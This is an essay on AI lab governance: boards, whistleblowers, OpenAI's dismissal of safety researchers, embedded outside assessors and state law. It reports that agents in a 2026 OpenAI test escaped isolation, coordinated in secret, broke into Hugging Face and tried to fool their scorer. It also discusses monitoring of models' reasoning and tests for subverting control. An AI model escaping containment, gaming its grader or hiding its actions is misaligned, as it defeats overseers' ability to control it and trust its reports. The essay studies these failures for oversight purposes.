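Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, argued in a 2026 paper that directors who push a mission too hard can defeat it. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided not to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and withdrawals by American state pension funds, Unilever overruled the board in 2022 and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

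Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, though other things were happening at the company, including a failed bid for a large consumer health business. More importantly, the directors got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried saw the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left.

He therefore preferred Anthropic's Trust as it stood before the listing, because a large majority of investors could end it. He said trustees who know this can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". They will back off if investors really dislike a plan, and so avoid a fight that would destroy their influence.

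That advice is sensible for an ice cream company, but at an AI lab, the model that investors most want released could also be the most dangerous. A trustee who always backs down when investors object strongly enough would then be least useful when most needed. Fried would presumably reply that a trustee who doesn't back down will lose anyway, as OpenAI's directors did. He may be right about a trustee who acts alone and without public evidence. A trustee would have a better chance if they could publish test results or call on a regulator with the power to stop the release.

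There is very little evidence on either side. Fried and Reiter counted only three companies that have given such guardians power over investors, and Anthropic's guardians have never fought publicly with its executives. Fried and Reiter also noted that Sutskever and Murati did not adopt the arrangement at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Both had seen what it could do to a chief executive, so their choice may reflect self-interest as much as a judgment about safety.

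### DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy

DeepMind tried to get outside oversight before OpenAI existed. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board that would oversee how it used their technology. Google never disclosed who was on the board, which reportedly met only once, in 2015. The founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had proposed a structure used by nonprofit groups, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google, which was paying for DeepMind's research, ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. DeepMind therefore has no director of its own who could block a profitable model. Hassabis could refuse to release one, but Pichai could overrule or replace him. An Alphabet director who sided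 with Hassabis would need shareholders' votes to stay on the board, and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of those votes.

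## What happens to safety staff who disagree

A director willing to block a profitable model still has to find out that something is wrong with it. Researchers and testers usually know first, so a board that otherwise hears only from executives depends on staff who disagree to tell it what the executives leave out.

OpenAI's outside directors learned about the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway. That employee had to decide whether to tell a director something the chief executive had not mentioned. Other employees' willingness to do the same probably depends on what happened to the last person who tried.

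### From a manager to the public

Safety staff raise most concerns only with their manager. This is usually the right approach, because a manager can add a test or postpone a training run the same afternoon. It works less well when the manager is also responsible for meeting the deadline, as Mia Glaese now is at OpenAI.

An internal hotline lets employees report concerns without going through their manager, often anonymously. But the lawyers and personnel staff who read the reports generally work for the chief executive. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only four people saw a test result, a complaint about it must have come from one of them.

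A board committee has the authority to act, but an employee who approaches it bypasses everyone who sets their pay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and shared it with some directors. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. According to his account, which thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers months earlier. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

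A regulator can demand documents and doesn't depend on the lab for funding, but it may not have staff who understand the problem. Until recently, it was also unclear which regulator would want to hear about a dangerous model.

Telling the public is the last resort because nobody can take the information back. It reaches rivals and thieves as well as voters, and an employee who discloses it usually has to resign first or expect to be dismissed.

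### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were most of what they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement and expected to lose his shares. After the terms became public, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promises they had made.

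These terms could have silenced the people a board or regulator would want to question, such as a researcher who had just resigned over a launch. They may have worked even if OpenAI never enforced them, because a former employee who kept quiet would not have learned whether OpenAI would carry out the threat.

Kokotajlo also complained about limits on people who stayed. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what they could publish. Miles Brundage also cited limits on publishing when he resigned two months later.

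On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and about half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism.

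They also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed". This was the most contentious request, because the employee would decide whether the other processes had failed. An employer could reasonably worry that a researcher who had lost an argument would conclude that they had. But if the employer decides, staff lose the protection whenever the employer is the problem.

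That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The company already had an anonymous hotline. It did not promise to tolerate public disclosure of its secrets.

### California's whistleblower rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, and from writing contracts that prevent those employees from reporting them.

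| Question | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | It leaves out contractors and many other staff |
| What may they report? | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
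| Whom may they tell? | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The list does not include journalists or outside testers |
| Is there an anonymous channel? | Large developers must provide one and give the employee monthly updates | In a small team, the details may reveal the author |
| What reaches the directors? | Reports and the company's responses, at least once a quarter | Officers receive them too, except anyone the report accuses |

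The quarterly rule is the most useful one for a board, since managers can no longer lawfully keep directors from seeing reports made through this channel. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter should also see these reports, because the company must give him any safety information that its own directors receive.

But a quarter is a long time when companies release major models about every 110 days. A report made just after one quarterly summary might not reach the directors until the model it concerns is already on sale. SB 53 doesn't stop companies from passing on urgent reports sooner, and a sensible board would insist that they do.

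The narrow definition of a covered employee is another weakness. A researcher who trains new models may be the first to see something alarming, but assessing its dangers may not be part of that researcher's job. California's general whistleblower law covers other workers who report suspected lawbreaking, but it would often not help AI researchers because much of what worries them is legal.

Employees who do qualify have a fairly strong position in court. They must show that their report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules don't provide the employee with an income while the case is pending, but they make it risky for the company to rely on a weak justification.

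### A petition and a resignation

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The final total was 1,171. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of these, about a third, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them that autumn.

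Signing the petition took little courage at OpenAI or Anthropic. The signers wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not accuse their employers of anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, both signed, so a junior researcher who added a name was agreeing with some of the most senior people in the company. The petition is therefore weak evidence that the same researcher could safely object to a particular launch. It was still useful to directors, who did not have to wait for an executive to tell them that hundreds of their own staff thought the industry might need to slow down.

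Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had given up his equity in Anthropic to leave, about ten weeks before its shares began trading. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right.

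Some of Coxon's colleagues thought he was right. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Hubinger made his comments while still working at Anthropic, which suggests that the company tolerates a good deal of open disagreement.

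Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached 100 million people within two days. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation posts received in 2024. paddo noted that Amodei agreed with the criticism and then published a plan to keep building, and concluded that Coxon and Amodei had never disagreed about the facts.

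If paddo is right, a better reporting channel would not have helped Coxon much, because Anthropic's leaders already knew what he wanted to tell them. He disagreed with their decision to keep going. An employee in that position can ask the directors to overrule the executives, try to change the law or public opinion, or leave. Less than three months after Coxon resigned, Anthropic delayed its next model, but there is no public evidence that his resignation was the reason.

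SB 53 also might not have protected Coxon. He trained models, and may not have counted as someone responsible for assessing their risks. The law does not protect posts on X, even by covered employees.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

The three people whom OpenAI dismissed at the start of October all worked on safety, and their jobs brought them into contact with people outside the company:

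- Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before it answers or acts. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.
- Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. She had previously led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and according to the three researchers' letter, she coined the term "pacing" that the July petition made popular.
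- Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment, worked on the break-in investigation and sought agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

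The researchers said nothing in public for a week. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three were responsible for overseeing safety at the company, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to work as they had before.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had opened an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate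 interests.

The letter and posts answer both the reasons OpenAI gave the researchers and several rumours:

| Allegation or rumour | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | The investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still writing its policies. He tried to follow them as they stood, and METR's trust depended on close contact. |
| Balesni shared too much with people outside OpenAI | He coordinated with directors and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |
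| Wang read an executive's email | She had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked for her access to end, but the IT department did not remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| They told *The Information* about a new, less monitorable model design | They were not the source and don't know who was. The article damaged their own work. |
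| They shared a memo written for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they think it rests on a mistake. |
| They told the press about their dismissals | They did not, and would have preferred to stay out of the news. |

OpenAI replied on X the next morning. In a post quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, praised the three for their work and their willingness to challenge ideas, and said it was deeply sad about the outcome.

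ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) pointed out that the statement did not explain what the breach was. OpenAI told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in, although Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard for his dismissal.

### What the evidence can settle

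The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say the company was still developing them during the investigation. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no clear policy on what to tell an investigator it had invited in.

All three worked on safety, which is consistent with either account. People whose job is to share information with outsiders have more chances than most to break a confidentiality rule, or to say something that executives would rather keep inside the company.

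The researchers and OpenAI disagree surprisingly little in public about policy. The researchers asked OpenAI to bring in outside assessors as it had promised, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion with other safety organisations. OpenAI answered that it was finalising contracts with assessors, and agreed that keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, itself included. This is weak evidence that OpenAI did not want to punish the researchers for their views. But agreeing with a principle is much easier for a company than giving up a design that makes its models better but harder to monitor.

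Much of the dispute is about facts that somebody inside OpenAI could check. METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak. The directors and executives Balesni mentions know whether they supported his work. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request, and her message to the executive would show how quickly she reported her mistake. Outsiders have none of this evidence, so they can't responsibly say who is right.

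The SSC could find out with help from OpenAI Group staff or a law firm that has not advised the company's executives. No reply from the committee or the other two bodies has become public, though the committee may have answered privately or started an unannounced inquiry. The researchers had asked OpenAI to share their letter widely inside the company. If the directors had briefly acknowledged it in public, the remaining staff would at least have known that they had read it.

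SB 53 may not help the three much, even though their work probably made them covered employees. It protects reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and the three don't mention making such a report in their letter. Sharing information with an outside evaluator is separate from such reporting and required OpenAI's permission. The two sides dispute whether the three had that permission.

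### Confidentiality and its effect on colleagues

*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) presented the dismissals as a conflict between secrecy and independent testing. AI labs have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face could help someone repeat the attack. Details of a training method could help a careless competitor catch up, and details of a lab's security could help a thief steal a model.

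Confidentiality also helps safety teams do their work. Research managers who expect safety staff to pass on what they learn will stop inviting them to meetings. OpenAI's statement that it cannot do its work without a high degree of trust is therefore reasonable. A company also can't easily let an employee keep their access during a month of hearings if it believes they are giving away secrets.

But dismissals also affect the employees who remain, and an unexplained one makes them careful about everything. Employees who think a colleague may have been fired for answering an investigator's question too fully will answer the next question less fully, whereas they have nothing new to fear if they know she was fired for selling secrets. Wang told those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

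A frightening dismissal increases the chance of silence most when few people know about a problem, and the most dangerous discoveries in a lab often start with one or two people looking at an odd result. Suppose each employee who notices a fault has a 60% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1% if five people notice (0.4⁵) and 16% if two do (0.4²). If a dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 20%, the chance of silence rises to about 33% with five witnesses (0.8⁵) and 64% with two (0.8²). These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, which could make silence more or less likely.

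Nobody outside OpenAI has measured whether its staff now report less. The evidence that they do comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and naturally think their dismissals did harm. What the remaining staff could lose is clearer, because someone who leaves shortly before a stock market listing normally gives up any shares they have not yet earned.

OpenAI could reduce the harm without deciding that it was wrong about the three. The researchers asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. Such a policy could list what employees may share freely, what needs a manager's approval, and who makes urgent decisions when an investigator calls. It would protect secrets better than fear does, because frightened employees may stop asking for permission.

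Before dismissing anyone who investigates incidents or tests models, the company could also have the SSC review the file. If the company has to act at once, the review could follow within a few days. Executives could still dismiss someone who leaks, but they would have to give written reasons to directors who can check them, and the employee could respond to those directors before the decision became final.

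## Outside assessors and legal duties

An outside assessor can't lose a bonus or a promotion over an unwelcome finding, so labs, directors and governments have looked to outsiders for the independence that safety teams lack. But an assessor usually sees only what the lab chooses to show, and needs the lab's permission to do another assessment.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

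In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hacking problems, inside what it believed was an isolated system. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

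OpenAI then invited METR to study what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working alone, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible problems and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

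The investigators had unusually good access. They obtained about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and for the first two visits it supplied only about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back a third time and supplied a much fuller one. Without the third visit, METR would have judged the incident from roughly a fifth of the records it eventually had.

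METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying about the records but could not rule it out, and worried that the model's analysis was too charitable to the other agents.

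OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and left out several matters a board would want to understand, including earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test the developer's remedies, which could take weeks or months.

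METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. OpenAI also allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. METR stated that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

That is reassuring, but METR also disclosed that its staff knew their report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. This pressure could exist without any threat from OpenAI, because an assessor who depends on invitations has some of the same reasons to be tactful as an employee who depends on a manager.

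### From a promise to a pilot

Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on a lab's monitoring and procedures, which testers don't see if they receive only the model.

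OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required its external testers to get written approval before publishing and made the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by those terms could not freely tell readers how little it had seen. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and promised that payment would never depend on the results.

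In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" for OpenAI on 12 September. This was a large promise, because a lab's employees can usually read internal discussions, ask colleagues about odd results, and come across projects that nobody thought to mention. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges that month but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

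OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September and wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether staff had followed the conditions in them and whether training rewarded deception. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Security researchers commonly give companies similar notice, because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. A delay is less justified when an assessor finds that a model deceives its developers, and it could mean that customers hear about the problem only after the launch.

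### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

| Assessor | Team and time | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to |
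| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the company's monitoring | The first assessment covers one run |
| Transluce | Some of its staff for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

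Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, which OpenAI restated as claims for Apollo to test. OpenAI claimed that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims for an outsider to check because evidence could show any of them to be false.

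Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The rule about conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

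By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's November description, which promised access to selected models, both released and unreleased, for the first stage alone. EconoTimes gave only a brief account of the dispute, and the access may still widen. But Apollo can at least complain while the work is going on, which OpenAI's 2025 contract terms would have made difficult.

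METR has more freedom, but only within the chosen training run. It may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, using samples of the model at different stages and records from OpenAI's monitors. It can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, which is more valuable than repeating those tests.

Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving their models. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, although a company that OpenAI might still want to buy is awkwardly placed to criticize it. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without being much of a check on OpenAI.

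Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

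Transluce's report can discuss only released models. If it found the same tendencies in an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, Transluce could not tell the public. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the design of unreleased models secret, but reporting that a model hides its cheating would not require Transluce to describe how OpenAI built it.

### The committee's part

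The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive Transluce's full findings. This could matter more than the public report, because managers cannot edit what the directors read. The directors can also compare the full text with the published version, so executives who cut a finding to avoid embarrassment might have to explain why.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact there. It can then take the dispute to executives and the SSC, and if that fails, it can approach the SSC directly. This gives the directors a chance to settle the matter, but the published terms set no deadline and do not require OpenAI to grant access in the meantime. A three-week dispute would therefore take up half of the six-week pilot.

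The SSC's part-time members will also need to find time to read what they receive. They could ask Transluce's staff to brief them without managers present, which would cost almost nothing.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantial conversation.

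The rule about unapproved employees is probably the most damaging restriction. A researcher worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to discuss it with an assessor who must tell the company first. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers six weeks earlier had already given employees reason to be careful.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. There are other good reasons to be cautious about access. METR assessed Anthropic that same month, and a group that works with rival labs could unintentionally pass secrets between them. If outsiders could read every Slack message, employees might have their frankest discussions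 elsewhere.

These are good arguments for starting small, but OpenAI would have known most of them when Altman made his promise in September. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI did not mention that promise. It presented the programme as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible.

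Anthropic's pledge should be judged by the same test. The phrase "employee-level access" does not specify who chooses the evaluators, whether staff can speak to them in private, or what they may publish. An assessor could read every document at Anthropic and still have little effect if the company controlled the report.

### What the law requires

A company can withdraw a voluntary programme, so it matters what a lab would still have to do if it stopped using outside assessors. Three sets of rules address this, but all leave the lab a good deal of choice.

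| Rules | Main duty on governance | Status in early December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance | In force since 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with faster reports of incidents | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
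| EU Code of Practice | Give named people or bodies responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risk | Voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet have applied since August 2025 | The European Commission, which has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |

Besides protecting whistleblowers, SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. A company that changes the framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

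SB 53 makes a lab's own rules enforceable, which is an improvement on a promise in a blog post, but it does not say what the rules must be. A lab does not need a board committee, a chief risk officer or an outside assessor, as long as it describes its arrangements accurately and follows them. Because the lab must keep the promises it makes, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will generally allow 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

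These deadlines would not have made OpenAI notice the Hugging Face attack any sooner. When a deadline runs from discovery, a lab with poor monitoring gets more time because it discovers problems later. The attack also may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and the most relevant part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

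The European rules come closest to regulating reporting lines. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, and the Code of Practice is a way for them to show that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its commitment on responsibility separates four jobs:

1. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
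2. Executives in charge of research or products take responsibility for the risks their work creates.
3. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or product development.
4. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works.

This is close to the three lines model with the board on top. Mia Glaese now runs both research and safety at OpenAI. She could hold the second job, but OpenAI would need someone else for the third if it followed this arrangement. Under the Code, a signatory that assigns all four jobs counts as having met the commitment, though a company may try to show that a different arrangement works as well.

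Signatories to the Code also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The company chooses the evaluator. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a large lab they are a greater threat than a $1 million penalty in California.

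The law has already affected which risks OpenAI covers. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the framework it wrote to satisfy SB 53 and the European Code lists harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, so OpenAI had to cover it in at least one of the two documents.

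### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its embedded assessors. He had served an investigative subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His department had also negotiated the 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring.

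The main allegation against OpenAI is that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI left out or removed protections while training and testing its models, ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

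OpenAI has acknowledged that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But a lab can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, so removing some protections during a test is not reckless in itself. The harder question for OpenAI is whether its isolation and monitoring were good enough to make up for the missing protections, given that it had a week of evidence in its own systems and did not notice.

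Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, so the total could be far higher. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

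OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In its defence, the company pointed out that it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report", apparently METR's. That report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does little to show that OpenAI's response was adequate, because OpenAI had excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from METR's work. Other labs may also learn to invite assessors partly for legal protection, and to choose the scope accordingly.

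### Who controls the outsiders

The powers that determine whether a safety team is independent also determine, with small changes, whether outsiders are. An attorney general is useful to compare with the assessors.

| Power | METR in summer 2026 | Transluce's pilot | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them? | OpenAI invited METR | OpenAI agreed to Transluce and approves its staff | California's voters |
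| Who pays? | METR, with free model use from OpenAI | Transluce, with computing costs covered by OpenAI | The state |
| Who informs them? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, under subpoena |
| Who limits their work? | OpenAI set the scope and could redact | OpenAI decides on access and can request redactions | The law and the courts |
| Who can end it? | OpenAI, by not inviting them again | OpenAI, by not agreeing to a second stage | Not OpenAI |

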